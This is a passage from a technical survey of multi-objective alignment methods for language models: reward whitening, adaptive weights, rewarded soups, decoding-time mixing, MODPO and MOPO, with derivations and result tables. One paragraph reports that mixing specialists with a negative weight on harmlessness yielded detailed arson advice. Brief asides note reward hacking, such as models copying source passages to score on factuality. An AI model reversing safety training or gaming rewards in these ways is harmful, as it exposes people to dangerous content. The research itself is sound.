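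### Rewards that overlap

Even when rewards have equal scales, correlations between them can make some objectives count more than their weights suggest. If a developer gives three rewards equal weight and two of them always agree, whatever those two measure counts twice. Olaleye and colleagues correct for this by whitening, which turns correlated scores into uncorrelated components. They multiply the vector of normalized rewards by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the rewards' correlation matrix, and then apply the weights to the result. They acknowledge that this suits only one interpretation of the weights, since a developer whose weights refer to the raw rewards has no reason to correct for correlation.

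Whitening can turn a reward into a penalty. With two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, the second gets a negative weight once their correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is about 0.55. In a mathematics training run with these weights, the model earned the reward for using a set answer format only if its answer was correct, so the two rewards started with a correlation of about 0.98. The effective weights were then about 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for format. The model learned to give correct answers in the wrong format, and its average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

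The gains elsewhere were confined to training. The runs used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool calling:

| Rewards | Training reward: GRPO | GDPO | Whitened | Held-out accuracy: GRPO | GDPO | Whitened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 1.013 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.116 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

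Olaleye and colleagues advise against using whitening to improve accuracy on new prompts. Their table is also a useful independent check on GDPO, which beat GRPO on held-out accuracy only with three rewards. The batches were small, and the accuracies in the last row come from only two runs per method.

### Changing the weights during training

Reward scales also change as a model learns. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAW* that once a model has nearly mastered an objective, the remaining differences in its score are mostly noise, and that per-reward normalization magnifies them. In their example with four responses, fluctuations of 0.05 in a mastered reward become normalized scores of 1.41. The objective the model is still learning has scores of up to 1.73, and adding the two sets of scores reverses the order of the best two responses.

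Their method recomputes the weights for every batch. It calculates the coefficient of variation of each objective's reward (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and sets the objective's weight to its share of the sum of these coefficients. For a reward of 0 or 1 that the model earns with probability p, the coefficient is √((1 − p)/p). If the model earns one reward 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, their coefficients are 0.33 and 3, so the rarer reward gets 90% of the weight.

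On the Berkeley tool-calling test, SAW raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 32.6% to 33.5% under GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% under GDPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.1 points under GRPO and 1.0 points under GDPO, but plain GDPO was worse than plain GRPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, SAW raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 under GRPO, although the same AI judge supplied both the training rewards and the final scores. These improvements are small, but SAW added less than 3% to training time.

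The coefficient of variation depends on a reward's zero point. Adding 3 to every score of a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 changes no ranking, but it cuts the coefficient from 1 to 0.25. Bradley-Terry training does not determine this constant, so SAW is poorly suited to learned reward models unless the developer picks a zero point. He and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also tested only two rewards at a time.

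An earlier proposal uses progress on the Pareto front as its signal. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, test the model on validation data after each step, compute how much hypervolume it adds to the front found so far, and multiply the next step's rewards by

0.5 + 1.5 tanh(added hypervolume).

The multiplier is 0.5 when the model adds nothing and approaches 2 when it adds a lot. The multiplier applies to the whole weighted sum, so it changes the strength of the update but not the balance between objectives.

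Under GRPO, the multiplier should have no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any common factor. Yet Lu, Wang and colleagues report that it raised accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% and shortened answers from 701 to 619 tokens when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on mathematics, with half the weight on accuracy. Unless their code applies the factor after the division, differences of that size are probably variation between runs. That casts doubt on the similar gains they report with REINFORCE, an older algorithm for which the factor does matter. With REINFORCE, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 80.5% and length fell from 837 to 827 tokens.

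Their second method does change the balance. At every step, it computes a separate gradient for each objective and moves weight towards objectives whose gradients agree with the overall direction of training. In the tool-calling comparison by He and colleagues, the method made each step 159% to 189% slower with only two rewards and scored about the same as SAW.

Lu, Wang and colleagues justify changing the weights partly by claiming that fixed weights provably miss non-convex parts of the front. As the previous section explained, that theorem doesn't apply to average scores when all stochastic policies are available. These experiments give more support to their other reason, which is that some objectives stop improving early but still take up part of the update.

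### How much control the weights still give

Putting rewards on a common scale doesn't make the weights a reliable way to control a model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correct mathematical answers at 1 and lowered the weight on short answers for a 7-billion-parameter model. At length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO, and it didn't consistently rise. It clearly rose only at 0.25. Their explanation is that keeping answers short is so much easier than getting them right that the model does it at almost any weight.

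Changing the reward worked better. When a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of overlong answers. With equal weights, the new rule raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. The developer had to decide that correctness comes first and build that priority into the reward.

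All of these methods still produce one model per run, so N trade-offs take N runs. Adaptive weights make those runs harder to plan. He and colleagues let developers multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but the product still changes from batch to batch. A developer who wants a slightly more harmless model therefore can't tell from the last run how much to change the priorities for the next.

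## Rewarded soups and decoding-time mixing: combining separately trained models

Two methods can serve any weighting after one training run per objective. Both train a specialist model on each reward and combine the specialists once a user states preference weights. Rewarded soups average the specialists' parameters into one model, while multi-objective decoding keeps the specialists separate and mixes their predictions word by word. With three objectives, covering the previous section's grid of 66 weightings would take three training runs instead of 66.

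### How to make a soup

The recipe in *Rewarded soups* has four steps:

1. Take one model that already follows instructions, and make a copy for each reward.
2. Fine-tune each copy with reinforcement learning on its own reward. This gives specialists with parameters θ₁, ..., θₘ.
3. Choose mixing coefficients λ₁, ..., λₘ, which are non-negative and sum to one, and compute the average λ₁θ₁ + ... + λₘθₘ.
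4. Run the network with these averaged parameters. It is the same size as one specialist and costs the same to use.

Without more training, the developer can set λ equal to the user's preference weights, or try several values on validation prompts and keep the best.

There is no obvious reason why averaging the parameters of a nonlinear network should give a sensible model. The method rests on two working hypotheses. The first is linear mode connectivity, which requires that for every objective k and every choice of λ,

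J_k(λ₁θ₁ + ... + λₘθₘ) ≥ λ₁J_k(θ₁) + ... + λₘJ_k(θₘ).

With two specialists, the right-hand side traces the straight line between their scores. A developer could reach that line by sending each prompt to a randomly chosen specialist. The hypothesis is that a soup does at least as well on every objective while using only one network.

The second hypothesis is that the soups cover the Pareto front, meaning that every score vector on the front belongs to some soup. The front is defined over the models that the same fine-tuning procedure could produce, because better data or a better algorithm might always move it outward.

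If the second hypothesis holds, then for any user whose reward is a weighted sum of the trained rewards, some soup maximizes that reward. This lemma follows because at least one maximizer of a weighted sum lies on the Pareto front, and the soups include a model for every point on the front. The lemma doesn't establish that the right λ equals the user's weights. It also assumes most of what a skeptic would doubt, so the case for soups depends on experiments.

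### Soups against models trained on weighted rewards

The language experiments in *Rewarded soups* used LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned beforehand to follow instructions. The specialists were trained with PPO and low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen model. The six experiments covered news summaries, Reddit post summaries, Stack Exchange answers, movie reviews, a general assistant with two rewards, and a general assistant with four.

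For summaries, one reward model focused on completeness and the other on factuality. For the remaining tasks, the reward models all scored whether a response was adequate, but differed in architecture and training. Those rewards probably conflict less than helpfulness and harmlessness do.

With two rewards, the soups scored above the straight line between the specialists, as the first hypothesis requires. Evidence for the second is thinner. Only the two summarization experiments compared soups with models trained on a range of weightings. The comparison used a reversed form of hypervolume, the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better:

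| Task | Soups | Models trained on weighted rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |

The soups were about 8% worse on news and 1% better on Reddit posts. The other language experiments included this comparison only at equal weights, if at all.

*Rewarded soups* also estimates how many models must be trained on weighted rewards to match soups made from two specialists. It draws a user's weights at random and compares the best of 11 soups for that user with the best of M models, each trained on a different weighting. M had to be much larger than two before the weighted-reward models caught up. This is the strongest argument for the method, because a user can choose from many more soups than trained models, even if each soup is slightly worse than a model trained for the same weights.

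Setting λ equal to the user's weights was close to the best choice in an image captioning test with two overlapping text metrics. But in a simulated walking task, a model trained on equally weighted rewards slightly beat the soups, so the second hypothesis didn't hold exactly even in the original experiments.

### Why averaging can work

Fine-tuning usually changes a pretrained model's parameters only a little. Specialist models fine-tuned from the same starting model therefore tend to stay in one region of parameter space where performance is good, and the straight line between them stays in that region too. Networks trained from scratch lack this property, so averaging their parameters generally fails.

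Over small distances, a network's output is also close to a linear function of its parameters, so averaging the specialists' parameters gives nearly the same output as running every specialist and averaging their outputs. Suppose a network's output is the square of its only parameter, which starts at 1. If training moves two specialists' parameters to 0.9 and 1.1, their outputs average 1.01, while the averaged parameter gives 1.00. If it moves them ten times as far, to 0 and 2, the outputs average 2 while the averaged parameter still gives 1, so the error is a hundred times as large.

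*Rewarded soups* tested this explanation in image captioning. Averaging the specialists' predictions worked better than averaging their parameters, but it doubled the computation needed to run the system.

Staying in a good region doesn't guarantee the best trade-off. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, illustrate this with a model that has just two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

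r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The first specialist ends at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). With equal weights, the results are:

| Parameters | r₁ | r₂ | Equally weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the specialists, (2, 0) | −2.00 | −5.00 | −3.50 |
| Best soup for any λ, (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
| True optimum, (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.60 |

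The second reward falls off four times as steeply in y, so the best compromise is halfway between the two specialists in x but closer to the second in y. No single λ can match both coordinates. Choosing λ on validation data recovers much, but not all, of the loss.

Both rewards are concave, so linear mode connectivity holds in this example, but the soups still don't cover the front. The model at (1.6, −0.26) scores −1.96 and −4.13, which beats the equal average on both rewards. A plot with soups above the line between two specialists therefore supports the first hypothesis but not the second.

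### The negative theorem

Averaging also has a weakness because different parameters can define exactly the same policy. In a transformer's attention layers, the query and key matrices affect the output only through their product. Flipping the sign of both doesn't change the model's behaviour, but averaging a flipped model with an unflipped one can cancel useful parameters. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) flipped these signs in the last two layers of one of two T5-large specialists. Soups performed about as well as mixing the models' predictions before the flip, but noticeably worse than mixing after it. This shows that soups depend on how each policy is parameterised. Ordinary fine-tuning from a shared start is unlikely to flip signs this way, so the test doesn't measure how often soups fail in practice.

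Shi and colleagues also prove, more generally, that for some sets of preference weights, no weighted average of the optimal specialists' parameters equals the parameters of the optimal policy. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* later restated this result in its appendix.

Their theorem covers a family of penalties called f-divergences, each defined as the average of f(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the starting model's responses. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the usual KL penalty. The claim can fail if any one of three conditions holds:

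- f is not a barrier function, meaning that its slope is finite at zero, so the optimal policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero;
- the penalty is the usual KL penalty;
- f is a smooth, strongly convex barrier function, and a particular equation involving its slope has only finitely many solutions.

"Can fail" means that for at least one combination of network, responses, rewards, preference weights, starting model and β, no average of the specialists is optimal.

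The counterexample for the KL penalty has three responses and three rewards. Reward i gives 1 to response i and 0 to the others. The starting model gives each response probability 1/3, and β = 1. Each specialist gives its own response a logit of 1 and the others 0. Logits are the scores a network exponentiates and normalizes to get probabilities. The network has two layers whose parameters multiply, so averaging the specialists' parameters gives response i a logit of λᵢ² instead of λᵢ.

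With preference weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the optimal logits are t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3, since adding a constant t to all of them changes nothing. The coefficients would have to be the square roots of these numbers. But the roots sum to at least 1.39, and the coefficients must sum to 1, so no soup is optimal. Setting λ equal to the preference weights gives:

| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
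| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Soup | 27.2% | 30.4% | 42.4% |
| Optimum | 23.0% | 32.1% | 44.8% |

The soup's weighted reward minus the KL penalty is 0.365, compared with 0.370 for the optimum and 0.333 for the starting model, so the soup achieves 87% of the possible gain. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for soups, but it is not a reason to expect a large loss in a particular language model.

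### Mixing log-probabilities

The KL penalty suggests another way to combine the specialists. If each one is optimal for its own reward, with the same β and starting model, then the rearrangement behind DPO gives that reward as

rᵢ(x, y) = β log( πᵢ(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Zᵢ(x).

Substituting these rewards into the weighted-sum optimum, π₀ · exp( (w₁r₁ + ... + wₘrₘ)/β ) / Z, gives

π₀ · (π₁/π₀)^w₁ · ... · (πₘ/π₀)^wₘ,

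apart from constants that don't depend on the response. The preference weights sum to one, so π₀ cancels, which leaves

π_w(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ · ... · πₘ(y|x)^wₘ.

Taking logarithms shows that the log-probability of a response under the optimal policy is the weighted average of its log-probabilities under the specialists, plus a constant. Shi and colleagues base their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), on this result. MOD doesn't use the reward models once the specialists are trained. In the three-response counterexample, it gives the exact optimum.

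A weighted product of the specialists' probabilities favors responses that are reasonably likely under both, unlike choosing a specialist at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the helpfulness specialist gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 1% and 29%, and the harmlessness specialist gives them 1%, 70% and 29%. Random choice gives C 29% of the time. With equal weights, the product gives C 63% of the time and A and B 18% each, because A and B are each very unlikely under one specialist. This should suit users who want every response to be acceptable on both objectives.

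The derivation requires the same β for every specialist. If specialist i has its own βᵢ, the product optimizes a sum that weights reward i in proportion to wᵢ/βᵢ. The reward of a specialist trained with a weaker penalty therefore gets more weight than the user specified.

### What token-by-token mixing loses

The product formula applies to whole responses, but language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To sample exactly from the product, the system would have to choose each next token s with a probability proportional to

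π₁(s | text so far)^w₁ · ... · πₘ(s | text so far)^wₘ · Z(text so far, s).

The last factor is a sum over every possible continuation of the product of the specialists' probabilities, each raised to that specialist's weight. It equals 1 if the specialists assign the same probability to every continuation, and it is smaller otherwise. Computing it is practically impossible, so MOD leaves it out.

Suppose a response starts with "a" or "b", and two equally weighted specialists each give both tokens 50%. After "b", they agree on the rest. After "a", the first specialist gives one continuation 99% and another 1%, while the second does the reverse. The factor that token-by-token mixing omits is 1 for "b" and 2 × √(0.99 × 0.01), about 0.2, for "a". The exact product therefore starts with "b" 83% of the time. Token-by-token mixing gives each token 50%, because the specialists disagree only after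 the first token.

In their experiments, Shi and colleagues also always take the highest-scoring token instead of sampling. They acknowledge that working token by token may reduce quality. Real specialists are also not optimal, and Shi and colleagues bound the resulting shortfall by 2e^C · L, where L is the largest error in any response's log-probability and C limits the KL divergence between the starting model and the specialists. This bound is loose for long texts. Errors of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens can add up to L = 2, which makes the bound about 11 when C = 1.

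MOD also has to run every specialist on every token, so m objectives need about m times the computation of a soup. All the specialists must be in memory, though the extra memory is much smaller if they are low-rank adapters on one shared model. But MOD can combine models of different sizes and architectures, as long as they divide text into the same tokens, whereas soups require identical architectures and a shared starting point.

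### Soups against MOD

Shi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B specialists with PPO for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, MOD improved the total score by 12.8% over a soup. The specialists' own scores put that figure in context:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Equally weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness specialist | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
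| Harmlessness specialist | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humour specialist | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Soup | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The humour specialist alone has a higher total than either mixture. For each of the ten mixed weightings that Shi and colleagues tried, one of the three specialists has a higher weighted total than both the soup and MOD. The soup beat MOD on three of the ten, all of which put a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness.

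This is also evidence against linear mode connectivity when rewards conflict. Sending each prompt to one of the three specialists at random would give average scores of 0.31 on harmlessness and 0.60 on humour, and the soup scores lower on both.

One possible explanation is that the mixtures stay closer to the starting model. If the specialists' parameter updates are equally long and orthogonal, the average of two is only 71% as long as either one, and the average of three is 58% as long. Mixing log-probabilities has a similar effect, because conflicting preferences partly cancel. A model that has changed less incurs a smaller KL penalty, so a lower reward doesn't by itself mean that MOD missed its target. Shi and colleagues could not check this, since their decoding procedure doesn't define a sampling policy whose KL divergence they could measure.

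MOD did better on Reddit summaries, where its front was generally above those of soups and multi-objective RLHF, but it fell behind multi-objective RLHF when balancing harmlessness and humour. Results varied widely with the weights in a mixture of three instruction-following models, one with 7 billion parameters and two with 13 billion. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1% on a coding test, compared with 41.7% for the coding model alone. With nearly equal weights, it scored 21.9%, below all three of its components.

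MOD also works with negative weights, which reverse what a specialist has learned. With weights of 3 on helpfulness and −2 on harmlessness, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −13.47, and the system gave detailed advice on arson. Soups with the same weights produced only a repeated word. Anyone who can combine a safety-trained model's predictions with another model's may therefore be able to use the safety training to produce harmful text.

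Even a perfect version of MOD would only reproduce the optimum of multi-objective RLHF with the same weights and β. The unknown constants Zᵢ(x) drop out of the derivation because a weighted sum is linear. A rule such as "maximize the lower of the two scores" would need those constants, which the specialists' probabilities don't determine. MOD reduces the compute needed to switch between weightings, but it can't reach trade-offs outside the set of weighted-sum optima.

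### Better ingredients and longer updates

Bone Soup, Xie and colleagues' method, trains each ingredient model on a mixture of rewards instead of a single reward. With m objectives, each ingredient puts a weight b on one reward and (1 − b)/(m − 1) on each of the others. To choose b, the developer trains versions with b = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for 20% of the full number of steps and keeps the value that gives the largest hypervolume. In the two-parameter example, ingredients trained with weights of 0.4/0.6 and 0.6/0.4 average to (2, −0.58), close to the true optimum at (2, −0.6).

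The mixing coefficients λ must then change too, so that Bλ = w, where the columns of the matrix B are the reward weights of the ingredients and w is the user's weights. With two objectives and b = 0.7, a user who wants weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gets the first ingredient unchanged. A user who cares only about the first objective gets coefficients of 1.75 and −0.75, which extrapolate beyond the trained models. The same happens for every user whose weight on the first objective is outside the range from 0.3 to 0.7.

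Xie and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B. The table gives the hypervolume for three pairs of objectives, where higher values are better. Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt.

| Method | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Faithful and preferred summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soups | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.61 |
| MOD | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.45 | 0.66 | 1.23 |
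| Bone Soup | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.12 |

In this comparison, soups and MOD are practically tied. Shi and colleagues had reported a clear advantage for MOD on the same kind of assistant task, so that advantage seems to depend on the details of training. On the first pair, however, soups followed the user's weights less reliably, with a controllability score of 0.84 compared with 1.00 for MOD.

In long-form question answering with the smaller T5-large model, soups had hypervolumes of 0.28, 0.82 and 0.17 on three pairs of objectives, and Bone Soup had 0.35, 0.86 and 0.20. Multi-objective RLHF had 0.27, 0.61 and 0.16, but this measure puts it at a disadvantage because its fronts contained only two or three models, compared with ten or eleven for soups. With three objectives, multi-objective RLHF's front dominated that of the soups, and Bone Soup's front dominated both. All these scores come from reward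 models or GPT-4, not human judges.

Part of Bone Soup's advantage may come from a final step that lengthens the update. After mixing, it moves the parameters a further 10% to 50% away from the starting model, by an amount chosen on validation data. The original soup method has no such step. If averaging shortens updates, lengthening them could also improve an ordinary soup.

In *LiNeS*, Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024) changed only the length of the updates, multiplying each layer's update by a factor that rises steadily with depth, on the grounds that early layers hold general features and later ones more task-specific features. For soups, the factor goes from 1 in the first layer to 2 in the last. They tested this on Llama-2-7B with two rewards for Reddit summaries, one for human preference and one for faithfulness. They report, in a plot without numerical scores, that the rescaled soups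 dominated ordinary soups over the whole range of λ.

That experiment doesn't separate the benefit of treating layers differently from the benefit of longer updates overall. A comparison with a soup that multiplied every update by 1.5 would have helped. Wang and colleagues did test a constant factor in image classification, where they averaged 70 models trained on the same task. Accuracy rose from 79.99% to 80.17% with the best constant factor and to 80.47% with the layer-dependent one, so longer updates accounted for a little over a third of the gain.

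### Soups as a baseline in 2026

More recent methods try to avoid using one fixed average for every input. *Multi-objective large language model alignment with hierarchical experts* (2025) and *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) both draw on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sets how much each component contributes. In principle, such a system could rely on its harmlessness expert for a dangerous request and its helpfulness expert for a routine one, whereas a soup uses the same parameters for both.

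Soups also remain a common baseline, including for MAESTRO, a method for choosing weightings. Their results depend on how researchers train the specialist models. *LLMdoctor* (2026) used a soup of two 7-billion-parameter models trained with DPO at β = 0.01, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, whereas the original language experiments used specialists trained with PPO. A β this small lets the specialists move far from their starting model, where averaging parameters is a poorer substitute for averaging predictions. If a soup does badly under those conditions, the specialists' training may be as much the cause as the averaging.

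## Multi-objective direct preference optimization

DPO needs one preferred response in each pair, but there is none when one response is more helpful and the other is safer. Multi-objective DPO (MODPO), introduced in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), avoids this problem by taking the pairs from a single objective and adding the other objectives to DPO's loss as a correction. It has the same optimum as multi-objective RLHF with the same weights, and took less than a third of the GPU time in the paper's tests.

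### Deriving the loss

Let π_w be the policy that maximizes the weighted sum of m rewards minus a KL penalty of strength β, and let π₀ be the starting model. The rearrangement behind DPO works for a weighted sum just as it does for a single reward:

w₁r₁(x, y) + ... + wₘrₘ(x, y) = β log( π_w(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) depends only on the prompt x. Now pick one objective, k, on which annotators have compared pairs of responses. Solving for its reward gives

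r_k(x, y) = (1/w_k) · [ β log( π_w(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x) − Σ w_i r_i(x, y) ],

with the sum running over all objectives except k. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators choose y⁺ over y⁻ with probability σ( r_k(x, y⁺) − r_k(x, y⁻) ), so Z(x) cancels again. Two quantities remain. The first is how far training has shifted the policy towards y⁺:

Δ = log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ),

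where π is the policy in training. The second is the weighted lead of y⁺ on the other objectives:

M = Σ w_i · [ r̂_i(x, y⁺) − r̂_i(x, y⁻) ],

where r̂_i is a reward model trained beforehand. The MODPO loss is

−log σ( (βΔ − M) / w_k ).

Zhou and colleagues call M/w_k the margin and call the models r̂_i margin reward models. When objective k has all the weight, M is zero and the formula reduces to DPO's loss. The change to DPO takes two extra lines of code.

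The method works even without real preference labels. A developer can label response pairs by coin flip, put all the actual objectives into M, and set w_k to 1. Because the labels are random, the loss is lowest when the predicted preference probability is 50%, which happens when βΔ = M. The reward models alone then determine how much the policy shifts.

### One pair, two weightings

Suppose β = 0.1 and the pairs come from helpfulness comparisons. In one pair, the preferred response y⁺ leads by 0.3 on helpfulness and trails by 0.4 on safety. The optimal Δ is the weighted lead divided by β:

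| Weights (helpfulness, safety) | Weighted lead of y⁺ | Optimal Δ | Chance of y⁺ over y⁻, from an even start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.24 − 0.08 = +0.16 | +1.6 | 83% |

With equal weights, the policy turns against the annotators' choice. The switch comes at a helpfulness weight of 4/7, or about 0.57.

Training can lower Δ even though the loss on a recorded choice of y⁺ always falls as Δ rises, whatever the margin. The margin only changes how strongly each recorded choice pushes Δ. With equal weights, M is −0.2, so the loss on a recorded choice of y⁺ starts at −log σ(0.4). That choice pushes Δ up with a strength proportional to σ(−0.4) = 0.40, while a recorded choice of the safer response pushes it down with a strength proportional to 0.60. With a helpfulness lead of 0.3, annotators choose y⁺ 57% of the time. The average push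 is therefore 0.57 × 0.40 = 0.23 upward and 0.43 × 0.60 = 0.26 downward, so Δ falls until the two balance at −0.5.

The correction thus depends on training the model on many similar pairs with mixed labels. Datasets often record only one choice per pair, and a model that memorized those choices would reproduce them at any weighting.

A simpler alternative is DPO loss weighting, which computes an ordinary DPO loss on each objective's labels and adds the losses using the preference weights. For a single pair, this drives σ(βΔ) towards w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, where p_i is the probability that annotators prefer y⁺ on objective i. Loss weighting therefore averages choice probabilities, whereas MODPO averages rewards. In the example above the results are almost equal, with a Δ of −0.49 for loss weighting. They differ more when the gaps are large, because a probability can't fall below zero. If y⁺ leads by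 1 on helpfulness and trails by 3 on safety, equal weights give a Δ of −10 under MODPO and −4.5 under loss weighting. If it trails by 6 on safety, the values are −25 and −5.5, so loss weighting hardly distinguishes a bad safety failure from a much worse one.

### Safety and question-answering results

For the safety test, Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of provocative prompts with separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model and trained at six weightings. They computed the harmlessness margin from a model trained with ordinary DPO, using β log(π/π₀) as its reward. They also used that model as the endpoint with zero weight on helpfulness, where the MODPO loss would divide by zero.

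In the first version of the test, two public reward models relabelled all the pairs and also scored the trained models, so the scores measured exactly what the labels expressed. MODPO's front was at least as good as multi-objective RLHF's. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness and RLHF slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusing to answer scores well and is easy to learn through reinforcement learning. At β = 0.1, the two methods had about the same KL divergence from the starting model for a given gain in reward. At β = 0.5, MODPO had a clearer lead but also a somewhat larger KL divergence. MODPO beat loss weighting and soups of DPO-trained specialists at both settings.

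The second version used the original human labels. GPT-4 judged harmlessness and GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness, and MODPO again had the better front.

These fronts slightly overstate the performance of every method. Zhou and colleagues tested each model every 0.1 epoch and plotted the checkpoints that reached a front, so checkpoints that scored well by chance were more likely to appear.

The question-answering test started from LLaMA-7B and used QA-Feedback, a dataset of answers based on Wikipedia passages. It paired overall human preference with relevance, factuality or completeness, at four weightings each. MODPO beat multi-objective RLHF on all three pairs at similar KL divergences. The gap was widest for relevance and factuality. Their reward models give only +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence, which may make reinforcement learning noisier. But the fronts were scored with the same reward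 models used in training. Some models with a high weight on factuality or completeness also learned to copy passages from the source, which avoids errors without producing a better answer.

The savings in compute are easier to verify:

| GPU hours to train one language model | Safety | Question answering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MODPO | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| Multi-objective RLHF | 13.8 | 34.0 |

### What MODPO leaves unchanged

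MODPO removes reinforcement learning, but it still optimizes a weighted sum, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may not combine linearly. It also needs a separate run for each weighting. At 4 GPU hours per run, the grid of 66 weightings from the earlier sections would take 264 GPU hours, while training three RLHF specialists for a soup would take about 41 at the per-run figure in the table. Later DPO variants avoid the repeated runs by giving the model the weighting as input.

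Faults in the margin reward models also carry over to the policy. With a safety weight of 0.5 and β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the safety gap shifts the optimal Δ by 0.5, which is enough to cancel the effect in the first row of the worked example. Because the pairs are fixed, training never scores the new kinds of response the policy starts to produce.

### Floors in place of weights

Some developers, like the one in the first section who needed a harmlessness score of at least 7, would rather set a minimum than a weight. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* introduces MOPO, which maximizes one primary objective, minus a KL penalty, while keeping every other objective above a minimum. MOPO scores a response y on objective i by p_i(y), the probability that annotators would prefer y on that objective to a response from a fixed comparison policy. It can estimate this probability from preference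 pairs alone, so it needs no reward models.

To enforce the floors, MOPO gives each secondary objective a multiplier λ_i, which grows while the policy is below the floor and shrinks towards zero while it is above. For any given multipliers, the best policy for a prompt is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( [ p₁(y) + λ₂p₂(y) + ... + λₘpₘ(y) ] / τ ),

where objective 1 is the primary one and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. This is a weighted sum again. With two objectives and λ₂ = 3, it is the optimal policy for weights of 0.25 and 0.75 and a KL penalty of strength τ/4. The floor spares the developer the search for those weights, but it can't reach any trade-off that a weighted sum of the same scores would miss.

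*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* nevertheless argues that methods based on a single combined reward can't recover the front. It illustrates this with two toy problems in which prompts and responses are numbers between 0 and 1. In the first, both rewards are concave in the response, so weighted sums can reach the whole front, and training misses most of it only because it uses a single weighting. In the second, weighted sums skip the intermediate responses. For the prompt 0, the responses 0, 0.5 and 1 score (0, 0), (0.25, −0.41) and (1, −0.69), and no weighting selects the middle one. But a coin flip between the other two averages (0.5, −0.35), which is better on both rewards, just as a coin flip between A and B beat response C earlier.

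In practice, developers rarely know the right floors for MOPO in advance, so at regular intervals the algorithm resets each floor to a fraction of the score that an earlier version of the model achieved. Such a floor limits how far the score can fall but doesn't guarantee a level that the developer chose. At each reset, the earlier version also becomes the new reference for the KL penalty. Because estimates from limited data are noisy, the method applies each floor to a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the score. In a test with explicit limits on response length, the average length stayed within the required range.

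The main experiments covered five starting models. The table gives normalized helpfulness and harmlessness scores, averaged over five runs. PARM steers a model during decoding with a reward model that takes the preference weights as input.

| Starting model | MODPO | PARM | MOPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| phi-1.5 | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.29, 0.26 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.38, 0.37 | 0.43, 0.41 |
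| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32, 0.33 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.45, 0.47 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.45, 0.48 | 0.53, 0.51 |

MOPO scored higher than MODPO on both objectives with every model. Its lead over PARM is less certain because the standard deviations are between 0.01 and 0.06 and PARM was ahead on Mistral. With humour as a third objective, MOPO scored 0.39 on helpfulness, 0.22 on humour and 0.17 on harmlessness, compared with 0.04, −0.09 and 0.08 for MODPO. MODPO clearly beat multi-objective RLHF in the three-objective test by Zhou and colleagues, so MODPO's results seem to depend heavily on the task and on who sets it up.

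### Steering around conflicting gradients

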